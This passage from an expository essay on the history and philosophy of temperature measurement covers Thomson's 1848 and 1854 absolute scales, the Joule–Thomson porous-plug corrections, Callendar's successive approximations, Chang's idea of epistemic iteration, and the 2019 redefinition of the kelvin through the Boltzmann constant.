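| 150 | 141.9 |
| 200 | 180.4 |

(The notes omit the value for 25, so the values after it stand beside the wrong air readings, with 53.3 next to 45 instead of 50.)

The first five degrees of the air thermometer correspond to 5.7 degrees on Thomson's 1848 scale, but the five from 95 to 100 correspond to only 4.4. By 200 °C the air thermometer differs from the 1848 scale by nearly 20 degrees. Regnault's mercury thermometers had all read within 1.3 degrees of the air thermometer at that temperature, but that agreement did not show how their degrees compared in Thomson's sense.

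### Joule and the conversion of heat

Carnot's theory required heat to pass through an engine without loss. James Joule believed that heat and work could turn into each other. In 1843 he reported that forcing water through narrow tubes warmed it, and that the work of raising 770 pounds by one foot could warm a pound of water by 1 °F. If heat can also turn into work, an engine must use up some of its heat in doing work.

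In 1848 Thomson thought it "probably impossible" to convert heat into work. He knew of Joule's experiments but objected that they showed only work becoming heat. Joule had already sent him a possible counterexample in July 1847. An electric current can cool the junction between bismuth and antimony, and Joule took this as heat turning into the mechanical force of the current. By 1851 Thomson agreed with him, but in *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* he admitted that no experiment had yet shown directly that heat disappears when an engine does work. The loss would be hard to detect over a small temperature range, since even a perfect engine working between 30 °C and 0 °C converts only about a tenth of its heat.

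The conversion of heat into work undermined Carnot's proof. With work measured in units of heat, engine A takes 100 units from the hot body, turns 30 into work and passes 70 to the cold body. Engine B, running backwards, uses 25 units of work to draw 75 units from the cold body and deliver 100 to the hot one. Together, the engines leave the hot body's heat unchanged, take 5 units from the cold body and produce 5 units of work. The work comes from the cold body's heat rather than from nothing, so Carnot's contradiction disappears.

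To recover the conclusion, Thomson needed a new axiom. He assumed that no machine can produce work by cooling a body below the temperature of the coldest of its surroundings. Otherwise a machine could run by cooling the sea. If A had a higher yield than B, the pair of engines would break this rule, so reversible engines working between the same temperatures still have equal yields. Rudolf Clausius had published a proof in 1850 from the axiom that a machine cannot carry heat from a colder to a hotter body without outside help. Thomson acknowledged Clausius's priority and noted that each axiom follows from the other.

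The conclusion still held, but the quantities changed. In 1848 Thomson calculated that a perfect one-horsepower engine, with its boiler at 100 °C and its condenser packed in ice, would melt about 0.94 pounds of ice a minute. He assumed that all the boiler's heat reached the ice. Subtracting the heat that becomes work and using the later value of Carnot's function gives about 0.82 pounds.

### The 1854 definition

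Once heat can turn into work, an engine takes in more heat than it gives out. *On the Dynamical Theory of Heat* contains a way of calculating the difference. Thomson divided a large fall in temperature among a long chain of reversible engines, each of which passes its waste heat to the next. Suppose that one of them takes in heat q + dq at temperature t + dt and gives out q at temperature t. If J is the work equivalent to one unit of heat, this engine does work J dq. By the definition of Carnot's function, the work is also qμ dt. Therefore

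dq/q = (μ/J) dt

Let Q₁ be the heat that enters the chain at the hot end, where the temperature is t₁, and Q₂ the heat that leaves at the cold end, where it is t₂. Adding up all the small steps gives

ln(Q₁/Q₂) = (1/J) ∫ μ dt

with the integral running from t₂ to t₁.

The left-hand side is the same for every reversible engine working between the two bodies. It involves only quantities of heat, so it does not depend on how anyone numbers temperatures. On the right, t can be the reading of any thermometer. If we stretch one part of its scale, μ becomes smaller there and the integral stays the same. So to decide how μ varies with temperature is to choose a temperature scale. The 1848 scale makes μ constant. If we instead let μ = J/T, the integral becomes ln(T₁/T₂), and

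T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂

In 1854 Thomson defined the ratio of two bodies' absolute temperatures as the ratio of the heat a reversible engine takes in from one to the heat it gives out to the other. If the engine takes in 400 units of heat from the hotter body and gives out 300 to the colder one, their absolute temperatures are in the ratio 4 to 3. The remaining 100 units become work, so the engine's efficiency is a quarter. In general, a reversible engine that takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out heat Q₂ at temperature T₂ has an efficiency of (Q₁ − Q₂)/Q₁, which equals 1 − T₂/T₁.

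The definition fixes only ratios, so Thomson still had to choose the size of the degree. He kept 100 degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water. If r is the ratio of heat taken in to heat given out by a reversible engine working between those points, and T₀ is the absolute temperature of freezing water, then (T₀ + 100)/T₀ = r, and

T₀ = 100/(r − 1)

Thomson's best value for T₀ in 1854 was 273.7, which corresponds to a ratio r of about 1.365. The modern value is 273.15. An error of one part in a thousand in r would change T₀ by about a degree.

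On this scale, absolute zero is the temperature of a cold body to which a reversible engine would give out no heat, because it would convert all the heat it absorbed into work. Guillaume Amontons (1663–1705) had located the zero by extrapolating the air thermometer's readings down to the point where the pressure vanished, which made it a property of air. Estimates of the zero based on Irvine's theory differed by thousands of degrees. Thomson's definition does not rely on the behaviour of air or on a theory of how bodies store heat.

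The 1848 scale has no lowest number. Each degree down the scale divides the 1854 temperature by about 1.0031, so going down 222 degrees halves it and another 222 halves it again, but no number of degrees brings it to zero. Thomson noted in 1848 that "infinite cold" on his scale corresponded to −273 °C on the air thermometer. In the title of the 1848 paper, "absolute" meant only that the scale was independent of any substance, not that it counted from an absolute zero.

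### Equal intervals on the two scales

In a note of 1881 to the reprint of *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale Founded on Carnot's Theory*, Thomson gave the relation between his two scales. If θ is the temperature on the 1848 scale and T the temperature on the 1854 scale, with the freezing point rounded to 273, then

θ = 100 × log(T/273)/log(373/273)

Halfway between freezing and boiling on the 1854 scale, T is 323 and the formula gives a θ of 53.9, whereas Steele calculated 53.3 from the steam data. At 150 °C the formula gives 140.3, compared with Steele's 141.9, and at 200 °C it gives 176.1, compared with his 180.4.

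Joule and Thomson, in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion* (1854), traced the error in the steam calculation to the assumed density. They concluded that steam is denser than the gas laws imply, by about 3 per cent at 100 °C and more than 13 per cent at 230 °C. Thomson had therefore underestimated the heat needed to make a given volume of steam, and so overestimated the yield of the hotter degrees.

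The formula for θ has the same form as Dalton's rule, with temperature in place of gas pressure. The pressure of an ideal gas at constant volume is proportional to T, so Dalton's rule and the 1848 definition give the same numbers for such a gas. A reading of 50 on an evenly divided air thermometer therefore becomes about 54 on both scales. Dalton had made each degree multiply the pressure by the same factor because several laws of heat then took a simple form. Thomson reached nearly the same spacing by requiring every degree to yield the same work.

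Both absolute scales can be calculated from the heat that reversible engines take in and give out. An engine working between 50 °C and freezing takes in 1.183 times as much heat as it gives out, and one working between boiling and 50 °C takes in 1.155 times as much. Joining the two engines multiplies these ratios, which gives 1.366 for the whole range. The 1854 scale makes temperatures proportional to the quantities of heat, so each interval is 50 degrees. The 1848 scale uses the logarithms of the ratios, which add when the ratios are multiplied, so the lower interval is 53.9 degrees and the upper is 46.1. On that scale, the midpoint between freezing and boiling is at about 46 °C.

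So the two scales put temperatures in the same order but differ in their intervals, as mercury and alcohol thermometers do. A peculiarity of one of the liquids might explain why those thermometers disagree, but neither of Thomson's scales depends on a substance, and no measurement of an engine could show that either scale was wrong. Other scales are also possible because, as Joule and Thomson pointed out, one can define temperature as Carnot's function or as any arbitrary function of it. The square of T, for example, would also give a scale that is independent of every substance, and its intervals would differ from those of both Thomson's scales.

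Mach counted three conventions in any temperature scale. Thomson had removed one, the choice of a substance, by using the heat exchanged by a reversible engine instead of a substance's expansion. He still had to choose the rule for assigning numbers. A realist could now say that the ratio Q₁/Q₂ for two bodies is a fact about their temperatures that could be measured with any reversible engine. But this fact does not determine whether temperature should be proportional to the heat or to its logarithm.

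### Why Thomson preferred the 1854 scale

The main reason was that the 1854 scale nearly matches the air thermometer. Joule had conjectured that Carnot's function, μ, equals J divided by the air-thermometer temperature counted from −273 °C, where J is the work equivalent to the heat that warms a pound of water by 1 °C. If so, multiplying μ by that temperature should always give J, or 1,390 foot-pounds. Thomson's steam figures gave 1,357 at 0 °C, 1,431 at 100 °C and 1,578 at 230 °C. This 16 per cent rise was evidence against the conjecture as long as physicists trusted the assumed density of steam.

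Joule and Thomson then measured the slight cooling of air forced through a porous plug. From the smallness of the effect they concluded that, to a close approximation,

μ = J/(272.85 + t)

where t is the reading of the air thermometer in degrees centigrade. The conjecture was nearly right, and the density of steam was what needed correcting. Defining T as J/μ therefore gives a scale on which the degrees are almost the same size as those of the air thermometer. Physicists could go on using Regnault's tables as they stood for most purposes. On the 1848 scale, they would have had to change 200 °C to about 176 and renumber almost every other temperature.

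In the note of 1881, Thomson described the 1854 scale as "practically more convenient" but did not call it truer. He added that Joule's discovery had not affected the 1848 scale. Thomson had to give up Carnot's account of what happens to the heat, but he could have kept his original degrees.

The 1854 scale also makes the main formulas simpler. The volume of an ideal gas at constant pressure is proportional to T, and the efficiency of a reversible engine is 1 − T₂/T₁. In terms of the 1848 scale, the volume of the gas grows exponentially and the efficiency is

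1 − e^(−0.00312(θ₁ − θ₂))

The one attraction of this second formula is that the efficiency depends only on the difference between the two temperatures. A fall of 100 degrees on the 1848 scale always converts about 27 per cent of the heat into work. On the 1854 scale, a fall of 100 degrees converts 27 per cent starting from 373 but only 10 per cent starting from 1,000. Thomson thus gave up the equal value of all degrees, which he had presented in 1848 as the characteristic property of his scale.

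The 1854 scale also requires fewer arbitrary choices. It is a ratio scale, so only the size of its degree is arbitrary, whereas the 1848 scale is an interval scale and needs an arbitrary zero as well. On the 1854 scale, calling one body twice as hot as another means that a reversible engine working between them takes in twice as much heat as it gives out. But the same fact can be expressed on the 1848 scale as a difference of 222 degrees.

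Theories of molecular motion could not have settled the spacing at the time either, because they differed on which feature of the motion temperature measured. According to NYU's notes, John Herapath held in 1820 that temperature is proportional to the velocity of the molecules, while John Waterston in 1843 made it proportional to their mass times the square of their velocity. In the later kinetic theory of gases, the molecules' average energy of motion is proportional to T, which fits Waterston's choice. Herapath's temperature would be proportional to the square root of T, and would read 51.9 at the point halfway between freezing and boiling on the 1854 scale.

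A conventionalist can therefore count the choice between the 1848 and 1854 definitions as an example of convention in physics, but the convention is narrower than the one Regnault faced. Once physicists had agreed on T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂ and on the size of the degree, every temperature had a definite value, and an air thermometer's reading could be wrong. To find out by how much, they had to connect the definition to instruments they could build. The formula μ = J/(272.85 + t) was only approximate, and it still contained the reading of an air thermometer.

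## Correcting gas thermometers by repeated approximation

Thomson's 1854 definition fixed the ratio of any two temperatures in terms of an engine that nobody can build, so physicists applied it by correcting gas thermometers. Joule and Thomson forced air through a porous plug, measured how much it cooled, and calculated from this how far an air thermometer departs from absolute temperature. Their corrections were about 0.04 degrees at 40 °C and 0.4 degrees at 300 °C. An exact correction requires the absolute temperature, which is what the correction is meant to find. In 1887 the British physicist Hugh Callendar started from the air thermometer's reading, corrected it, and repeated the calculation with the corrected value. Chang regards this as a case of epistemic iteration, in which investigators start from an imperfect standard and use the results to correct it.

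### Why an ideal gas would read absolute temperature

To use a Carnot engine as a thermometer, an experimenter would use the object as the hot body and melting ice as the cold one, then measure the heat the engine takes in and the work it does. The efficiency would give the ratio of the two temperatures. But the engine has to be reversible, so heat may pass only between bodies at the same temperature, and heat does not flow without a temperature difference. The engine runs more slowly as the difference shrinks, so a perfectly reversible one would never finish a stroke.

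Real engines also have friction and leak heat, and even small losses affect the temperature calculated from their work. A reversible engine running between steam at 100 °C and melting ice converts 26.8 per cent of the heat it takes in into work. If friction wastes a hundredth of that work and the experimenter treats the engine as perfect, they will calculate the steam's temperature as 98.6 °C. This error of 1.4 °C is far larger than those of Regnault's air thermometers.

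A gas can take the engine's place if it satisfies two conditions. The first is that it obeys the gas law exactly, so that pv = Rt, where t is the air thermometer's reading counted from the point at which the pressure would vanish. When such a gas expands at constant temperature from volume v₀ to v₁, it does work

W = Rt ln(v₁/v₀)

Suppose this gas goes through a Carnot cycle in which the cold body is cooler than the hot body by a tiny amount dt. The net work is dW = R dt ln(v₁/v₀), so dW/W = dt/t. By Thomson's definition, the net work is also a fraction dT/T of the heat taken in. If that heat equals W, the two fractions are equal, and t is proportional to T at every temperature.

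The second condition is therefore that the gas, when expanding at constant temperature, turns all the heat it absorbs into work. NYU's notes call this Mayer's hypothesis, after the German physician Julius Robert Mayer.

Joule had tested whether expansion alone uses up heat in 1844. He let air at 21 atmospheres rush from one copper vessel into an evacuated one, with both under water. The air did no work on anything outside, so if expansion alone used up heat, the water should have cooled. Joule detected no change. In *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*, he and Thomson calculated that he could hardly have detected the cooling. The air by itself would have cooled by about 2.8 °C, but there was only 0.13 pounds of it. Spread over 16½ pounds of water and 35 pounds of metal as well, the cooling came to 0.003 °C.

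### The porous plug

Joule and Thomson needed to measure the cooling in the air itself. They pumped air through a coil of copper pipe in a water bath, which brought it to the temperature of the bath, and then through a tightly packed plug of cotton wool or silk (in one series, a rolled-up silk handkerchief). The air lost pressure as it passed through the plug, and a thermometer measured its temperature on the other side. They held the plug in a boxwood nozzle instead of the brass one they had used before, because wood conducts less heat.

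Closing a stopcock for a few seconds could change the stream's temperature for several minutes, and longer closures affected it for nearly half an hour. So they ran the pump for at least an hour and a half before recording anything. The table gives the averages of their main series and the cooling per pound calculated from those averages.

| Fall in pressure (pounds per square inch) | Cooling (°C) | Cooling per pound (°C) |
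|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | 0.108 | 0.017 |
| 8.1 | 0.146 | 0.018 |
| 18.6 | 0.365 | 0.020 |
| 21.4 | 0.354 | 0.017 |
| 39.9 | 0.707 | 0.018 |
| 64.5 | 1.110 | 0.017 |

The cooling is close to proportional to the fall in pressure. Joule and Thomson put it at 0.0176 °C per pound per square inch, or 0.26 °C per atmosphere. Carbon dioxide cooled about four and a half times as much. Their single experiment on hydrogen showed a very slight cooling, but they had little confidence in its size. (At room temperature hydrogen in fact warms slightly.)

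Mayer's hypothesis is nearly true of air. Joule and Thomson calculated that air, when slightly compressed, gives out only one part in 417 more heat than the equivalent of the work spent on it. For carbon dioxide, the excess is one part in 77.

To see how the cooling leads to a correction, let δ be the cooling per unit fall in pressure and C the specific heat of the gas at constant pressure, in units of work. Thermodynamics then gives

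Cδ = T(dv/dT) − v

If δ were zero at every temperature, v would be exactly proportional to T, and a constant-pressure gas thermometer would need no correction. A positive δ means v grows slightly faster than in proportion to T. For air at 17 °C and atmospheric pressure, a cooling of 0.26 °C means T(dv/dT) exceeds v by about 0.3 per cent.

Regnault's kind of data could not have supplied this. Joule and Thomson pointed out that an experimenter could know a gas's pressure in every possible state and still learn nothing about its absolute temperature. The experimenter would know only how the pressure varied with the reading of some other thermometer. The cooling adds the missing information because it connects the gas to heat and work, the quantities used to define absolute temperature.

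In 1854 Joule and Thomson had accurate measurements of the cooling only near 17 °C. To extend the corrections to other temperatures, they fitted a formula to three sets of data: their own cooling measurements, Regnault's coefficients for air at different densities, and his measurements of how far air departs from Boyle's law near 5 °C. The table shows how far an air thermometer reads above (+) or below (−) the absolute scale, as calculated from the formula, with both scales set to agree at 0 and 100.

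| Absolute scale, in degrees above freezing | Air at constant volume | Air at constant pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| 60 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| 80 | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | −0.18 | −0.20 |
| 300 | −0.41 | −0.44 |

The middle column is for Regnault's standard thermometer. At 300 degrees its error is only about twice what he took to be his experimental error. He had chosen air because air thermometers agreed with one another, and their degrees turned out to be very nearly equal in Thomson's sense as well.

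### Callendar's repeated correction

These corrections look circular because Joule and Thomson measured the cooling with mercury thermometers, and the formula for the correction contains T, which nobody could yet read off an instrument. The use of mercury thermometers is a minor problem, because an error in the cooling affects only the correction. If the degrees of their thermometers were 1 per cent too large, a correction of 0.4 degrees would be wrong by about 0.004 degrees.

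Callendar dealt with the second problem by successive approximation, in a scheme that the French chemist Henri Louis Le Chatelier also used. He wrote the law for a real gas as

pv = (1 − φ)RT

where φ is the small fraction by which the gas falls short of the ideal law. From the porous-plug experiments, he estimated that for air

φ = 0.001173 (p/p₀)(T₀/T)³

where p₀ is atmospheric pressure and T₀ the absolute temperature of melting ice. Combining this law with the equation for the cooling gives Cδ = 3φv, to a close approximation, so φ is a third of the 0.3 per cent excess calculated above. The experiments had shown how the cooling varied with the reading of an ordinary thermometer. Callendar put T in place of that reading, on the assumption that the two are nearly equal.

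Suppose that an air thermometer at constant atmospheric pressure reads exactly 50, and take T₀ as 273.15. If we choose the unit of volume so that v = (1 − φ)T, the calculation runs as follows:

1. At melting ice φ is 0.001173, so v is 272.830. In steam φ is 0.000460, so v is 372.978.
2. The thermometer reads 50 when its volume is halfway between these, at 322.904.
3. To find φ we need T. We use the air thermometer's reading, 273.15 + 50 = 323.15, which gives φ = 0.00070842.
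4. Dividing 322.904 by 1 − φ gives T = 323.133, or 49.983 °C. The air thermometer was reading 0.017 degrees too high.
5. We now find φ again, using 323.133 instead of 323.15. It rises to 0.00070853, and the corrected temperature rises by 0.00004 degrees.

A third round changes the result by less than a ten-millionth of a degree. Each change is about 3φ (1/470) times the previous one.

The same approach gives T₀, which the calculation also needs. At constant atmospheric pressure, air expands by about 0.3671 of its volume between freezing and boiling. For an ideal gas, this would put melting ice at 100/0.3671, or 272.4 degrees above absolute zero. Allowing for φ at the two fixed points reduces the expansion to 0.3661 and raises the estimate to about 273.1 degrees. The correction is much larger for the zero of the scale than for readings between freezing and boiling, because the thermometer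 already agrees with the absolute scale at both of those points.

### What would count as failure to converge

The method would fail most obviously if the corrections didn't shrink from one round to the next. In Callendar's scheme this could happen only if φ were larger than about a quarter. For air at atmospheric pressure, his formula reaches that value at about 46 degrees above absolute zero, but air is already liquid below about 80.

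Convergence of this kind is therefore almost guaranteed, so it is weak evidence that the answer is right. If Callendar had made φ ten times too large, the approximations would still have converged quickly, but to a correction of about 0.17 degrees instead of 0.017.

At 300 °C, Callendar's formula gives a correction of 0.20 degrees at constant pressure and 0.09 at constant volume, while Joule and Thomson had 0.44 and 0.41. Their figures were too large by a factor of about two at constant pressure and more than four at constant volume, probably because they had measured the cooling at only one temperature and had to infer how it varied. Exposing the error took new measurements of how the cooling falls as the air gets hotter, because repeating their arithmetic would not have revealed it.

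NYU's notes criticise Joule and Thomson for stopping after a single correction and set a harder test. The corrections must converge for every gas, and to the same values, because absolute temperature does not depend on any substance. Each gas cools differently and so has its own φ, and the arithmetic does not guarantee that a corrected carbon dioxide thermometer will agree with a corrected air thermometer. If the corrections converged to different values, either the cooling measurements or the theory behind the corrections would be wrong.

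Around 1900 the physicist R. A. Lehfeldt calculated the absolute temperature of melting ice from four gases.

| Gas | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 273.08 | 272.8 |
| Air | 272.43 | 273.27 |
| Nitrogen | 273.13 | 273.2 |
| Carbon dioxide | 268.47 | 274.83 or 273.48 |

Carbon dioxide has two corrected values because Thomson and the Polish physicist Władysław Natanson had measured its cooling differently. With Natanson's figure, the correction narrows the spread among the gases from 4.7 degrees to 0.7. With Thomson's, it narrows the spread only to 2.0 degrees and moves carbon dioxide from well below the others to well above them. The correction for hydrogen made its value less accurate by modern standards. Convergence was still only partial, and physicists rightly blamed the measurements of the cooling rather than the theory. By 1908, Daniel Berthelot, Edgar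 Buckingham and John Rose-Innes had used better data to calculate values that all lay between 273.1 and 273.2.

### Epistemic iteration

With φ fixed, Callendar's calculation resembles Newton's method for solving an equation. One guesses the answer, uses the equation to improve the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. The equation has a solution before the calculation begins. Chang's epistemic iteration also covers the longer process in which investigators revised φ, the instruments and even the definition of temperature. NYU's notes on his fifth chapter define epistemic iteration as a series of stages of knowledge, each built on the one before, that people create to better achieve certain epistemic goals. These goals include precision, consistency and scope.

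Hasok Chang says in The HPS Podcast episode *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that epistemic iteration was his way out of the circularity problem. Investigators adopt a thermometer without being sure of it, use it to study heat, and then go back and correct it.

A problem Daniel Fahrenheit faced in the eighteenth century shows how this can work. He wanted to know the temperature that two fluids reach when mixed, but the vessel also gives or takes heat. The vessel would not affect the result if it started at the temperature of the mixture, but that temperature was unknown. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the two fluids, measuring the mixture, and repeating the trial with the vessel starting at the temperature just measured. Suppose that the fluids alone would reach 45 degrees, that the vessel starts at 40, and that warming it takes a tenth as much heat as warming the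 fluids. The first trial gives 44.55 degrees, the second 44.96 and the third 44.996.

Chang distinguishes two kinds of progress, one of which is enrichment. In enrichment, investigators keep the system they started with and add to it, as when they put numbers on a thermoscope or extended the scale to furnaces and extreme cold. He illustrates this with a bridge called Bridge Street Bridge. A town with one bridge calls the road over it Bridge Street. When the town builds more bridges, it needs a name for the first one and names it after the street. Each step made sense at the time, even though the resulting name looks circular.

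In self-correction, inquiry that relies on a system ends up changing it. Chang compares this to seeing the scratches on his glasses by looking through them. The boiling point of water became an example. Joule and Thomson kept 100 degrees between freezing and boiling for convenience, but they thought physicists would eventually have to give one temperature, such as that of melting ice, a fixed number and measure the boiling point by experiment. An international conference did this in 1954, using a fixed point very close to the melting point of ice. Later measurements put the boiling point, which had been one of the two points defining the Celsius scale, at about 99.97 °C instead of 100 °C.

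Chang's first example of self-correction is the thermoscope. People accepted it because it mostly agreed with their sensations of hot and cold, and then trusted it over those sensations when the two conflicted. McCaskey (2020), in *The history of 'temperature'*, disputes part of this account. He argues that long before anyone made a thermoscope, kiln operators, who judged heat by test pieces and the colour of clay, and cooks, who waited for butter to melt, could distinguish how hot a thing was from how hot it felt. He also denies that there was ever a time, as Chang puts it, "before people could say with any confidence what it was that thermometers measured". According to McCaskey, people said that thermometers measured temperature, by which they originally meant a blend of contrary qualities such as hot and cold.

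McCaskey is right that the early users had a word and used it confidently. But their confidence did not extend to the question that troubled De Luc and Regnault, whether equal degrees marked equal differences. They did not even always attach the number to the temperature. In the 1750s the *Pennsylvania Gazette* reported that the liquid in a thermometer had risen thirty degrees, and it did not write of a temperature of sixty or seventy degrees until the 1780s.

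The objection about kilns and cooks is a bigger problem for Chang's history, because it means that the starting point was richer than bare sensation. The idea of iteration survives, since the objection only makes the chain of corrections longer. McCaskey himself concludes that the concept of temperature matured through four increasingly sophisticated types of measurement, which sounds much like enrichment.

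### Between foundations and coherence

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support and that all other justified beliefs rest on them. Thermometry had no such foundation. Fixed points varied with the vessel and the dissolved air, and investigators had to assume that liquids expand evenly. Their inquiry could not have begun if it had required secure foundations.

Coherentists hold that no belief justifies itself and that beliefs are justified by fitting together. This avoids the problem, but coherence alone is too easy to achieve. The mercury and alcohol thermometers would each fit with a different physics built on it. Coherence also gives no reason to change an already coherent system, even if the change would make it more precise.

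Isaac reports that Chang calls his view progressive coherentism. Chang agrees that there is no independent foundation, but he judges a system of beliefs by how it improves on its predecessor. He doesn't require investigators to justify every step, as long as each stage leads to a better one. The view is conservative because investigators begin by affirming an inherited system, while suspecting that it has faults. It is also pluralist because they don't have to accept the whole system or develop it in only one direction.

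Much depends on what counts as better. NYU's notes list virtues that various philosophers have proposed, including simplicity, accuracy, fruitfulness and explanatory power, and these can conflict. In the 1840s the mercury thermometer was far easier to use, but the air thermometer was more consistent. Regnault ranked consistency first because he wanted accurate steam tables, while a physician might reasonably have ranked it second. For air, the conflict later disappeared because the more consistent thermometer also proved to be close to the absolute scale, though Chang's account does not guarantee that this will happen.

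Another worry is that the idea of iteration fits too many cases. In The HPS Podcast, Chang asks whether he is treating everything as a nail because he has a hammer, and answers that he thinks iteration is very common. He also allows that the steps sometimes do not converge and people have to start again from somewhere else, and gives alchemy as an example. Because iteration can fail, the idea is more than a label for whatever scientists do, but often one can tell whether a line of inquiry is a dead end only by pursuing it.

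### Was there a true value to approach?

Chang objects to describing Callendar's corrections as bringing the air thermometer closer to the true temperature. NYU's notes quote him as holding that real values "only come into being as a result of a successful operationalization". He uses "operationalization" to mean connecting an abstract concept to actual measurements.

His reason is that absolute temperature, as Thomson defined it, belongs to an abstract system, the Carnot cycle. Investigators first form a concrete image of that system, such as a frictionless cylinder of steam or a thermometer filled with ideal gas, and then look for real apparatus that matches the image. An ideal gas thermometer would give one reading in each situation, but real gas thermometers give slightly different ones, so the match is imperfect and corrections improve it. On this account a measurement is valid when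 the systems correspond well. Nobody checks the measured number against a true one, because no such number exists before the match is made. Isaac quotes Chang's statement in *Scientific Progress* (2007) that truth in the sense of correspondence to reality "is beyond our reach".

Isaac accepts that accuracy, meaning closeness to true values, cannot serve as a test because nobody has independent access to those values, but he thinks precision can. Biologists who find that guinea pigs do not fit their idea of a rodent can change the category, whereas physicists whose thermometers put melting ice at 268 and 273 degrees cannot change the distance between those numbers, which was fixed before they began. They can reduce the disagreement only if the part of the world they are measuring is stable. Isaac concludes that when measurements become both more precise and more convergent, they represent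 features of the world that do not depend on our interests.

The dispute is partly about which stage of the history is meant. Chang's view is persuasive for the period before Thomson chose a definition. An investigator who had kept the 1848 scale could have corrected air thermometers towards it by the same method. An air reading of 50 would have become about 53.9, and the successive corrections would have converged just as well. No fact about heat determined which scale earlier thermometers had been approaching.

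Isaac's argument is stronger than Chang's for the period after physicists adopted the 1854 definition. Even with that definition and the choice of 100 degrees between freezing and boiling, physicists still had to find the absolute temperature of melting ice by measurement. An uncorrected carbon dioxide thermometer put it nearly 5 degrees too low and an air thermometer less than 1 degree too low, but corrections of very different sizes eventually brought the results for the different gases close to 273.15. Chang can reply that all these corrections rely on the same thermodynamics, so the agreement shows only that the system is coherent. But a coherent theory still gave 274.83 for melting ice when the value used for carbon dioxide's cooling was wrong, and physicists could not remove that error by convention.

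Chang's view also makes it hard to say what was wrong with the corrections of 1854. They were several times too large at constant volume. A realist can take this to mean that they overshot a value that already existed, even though nobody knew it. Chang has to mean that they differ from the results of later, more successful measurements. The two descriptions would lead to different conclusions only if physicists stopped improving their thermometers while some error remained. A realist would then call the accepted temperature wrong, while Chang would need some further inquiry to give the word "wrong" a meaning.

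## Agreement between methods in the 2019 redefinition of the kelvin

Since 20 May 2019 the kelvin, the unit of absolute temperature, has been defined by a fixed value of the Boltzmann constant, k, which converts temperature into energy, rather than by a property of water. Before the value became final, an international committee on thermometry required measurements of it by at least two fundamentally different methods. Three methods met the standard, and their best results differed by about one part in a million. Regnault had compared thermometers without a theory of heat, but each of these methods had its own equation, so when results disagreed, physicists could look for the term that was wrong.

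### From water to the Boltzmann constant

Thomson's 1854 definition gives the ratio of any two temperatures but does not set the size of the degree. From 1954, physicists set it by assigning exactly 273.16 K to the triple point of water (0.01 °C), the only temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour can coexist in equilibrium. Measuring any other temperature in kelvins meant finding its ratio to the triple-point temperature.

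The new definition defines the size of the degree in terms of energy. The atoms of a gas at temperature T have an average kinetic energy of ½kT in each direction of motion, and k is now exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A kelvin is therefore the rise in temperature that adds about 6.9 × 10⁻²⁴ joules to that average. Ratios of temperatures are the same as before, so the 1854 definition still holds.

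The new definition makes k exact, so physicists now have to measure the triple point of water, which was exact under the old definition. The triple point kept the value 273.16 K at the changeover, as Gaiser, Fellmuth and Gavioso (2022) explain in *2022 Update for the Differences Between Thermodynamic Temperature and ITS-90*, but it acquired an uncertainty of 0.1 millikelvin (mK, a thousandth of a kelvin) from the earlier experiments that measured k. With k fixed, a laboratory working at 20 K or 2,000 K no longer has to relate its results to water.

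If the value chosen for k had been ten parts per million (ppm) too high, the kelvin would have grown in the same proportion, and the triple point of water would later have measured about 273.157 K.

### The committee's conditions

The Consultative Committee for Thermometry (CCT) advises the international body that oversees the units of measurement. In *On a new definition of the kelvin* (2014), the CCT set two conditions:

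1. The relative standard uncertainty of the recommended value of k had to be below 1 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 ppm. (The true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within one standard uncertainty of the estimate.)
2. The value had to come from "at least two fundamentally different methods", with at least one result from each having an uncertainty below 3 ppm.

The first condition alone would have allowed the change years earlier. A 2010 recommendation on the website of the BIPM, the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, predicted that two more years of experiments would halve the uncertainty, then about 2 ppm. This was about right. CODATA, the group that recommends values of physical constants, gave k an uncertainty of 0.91 ppm in its 2010 adjustment, equivalent to 0.25 mK at the triple point. But the CCT noted that this value relied on only the acoustic method. Comparing acoustic thermometers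 with one another would not have revealed an error they all shared.

The second condition was not met until 2017. That year, in *For a new definition of the kelvin in 2018*, the CCT declared its requirements fulfilled, with three fundamentally different methods each reaching a relative uncertainty below 3 ppm.

### Three ways to measure k

Acoustic gas thermometry uses the speed of sound, which is higher in a hot gas because the atoms that carry the sound move faster. In a very dilute gas of single atoms, such as argon or helium, the speed w satisfies

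w² = 5kT/(3m)

where m is the mass of an atom. The factor 5/3 is the ratio of the two specific heats that Gay-Lussac and Welter had measured for air. For a gas of single atoms, theory gives it exactly. At the triple point T was known by definition, so measuring w gave k. Sound travels through argon there at about 308 metres per second, and an error of 1 ppm in k corresponds to an error of only 0.15 millimetres per second.

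Moldover, Trusler and colleagues (1988), in *Measurement of the Universal Gas Constant R Using a Spherical Acoustic Resonator*, filled a metal sphere with argon and measured its resonant frequencies. They calculated the speed of sound from these frequencies and the size of the sphere, which they found by weighing the mercury needed to fill it. Their result for the gas constant, which is k multiplied by the number of particles in a mole, had an uncertainty of 1.7 ppm and was 1.0 ppm above today's exact value. Later experimenters measured the cavity with microwaves, whose speed in a vacuum is exact by definition. Because real atoms attract and repel each other, they also measured at several pressures and extrapolated to zero pressure. Gavioso, Steur and colleagues (2026), in *Dissemination of thermodynamic temperature by gas thermometry below 300 K*, report that the best uncertainty was 0.6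 ppm by 2017.

In dielectric-constant gas thermometry, the experimenter fills a capacitor with helium. An electric field pulls the electrons of each atom slightly to one side, and this lets the capacitor store a little more charge than it would when empty. If ε is the ratio of the full capacitance to the empty one, then for a dilute gas at pressure p

ε − 1 = αp/(kT)

where α measures how easily the field distorts an atom. Physicists calculate α for helium from quantum theory, and measure the pressure by balancing the gas against weights on a piston. The effect is small. Even at 70 times atmospheric pressure, helium raises the capacitance by only about half a per cent, so a result good to 2 ppm requires comparing capacitances to about one part in a hundred million. The gas also squeezes the metal of the capacitor, which calls for a further correction.

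Johnson noise thermometry needs no gas. The electrons in a resistor move about at random, and their motion produces a small fluctuating voltage. In 1928 the physicist Harry Nyquist showed from thermodynamics that its mean square is

⟨V²⟩ = 4kTRB

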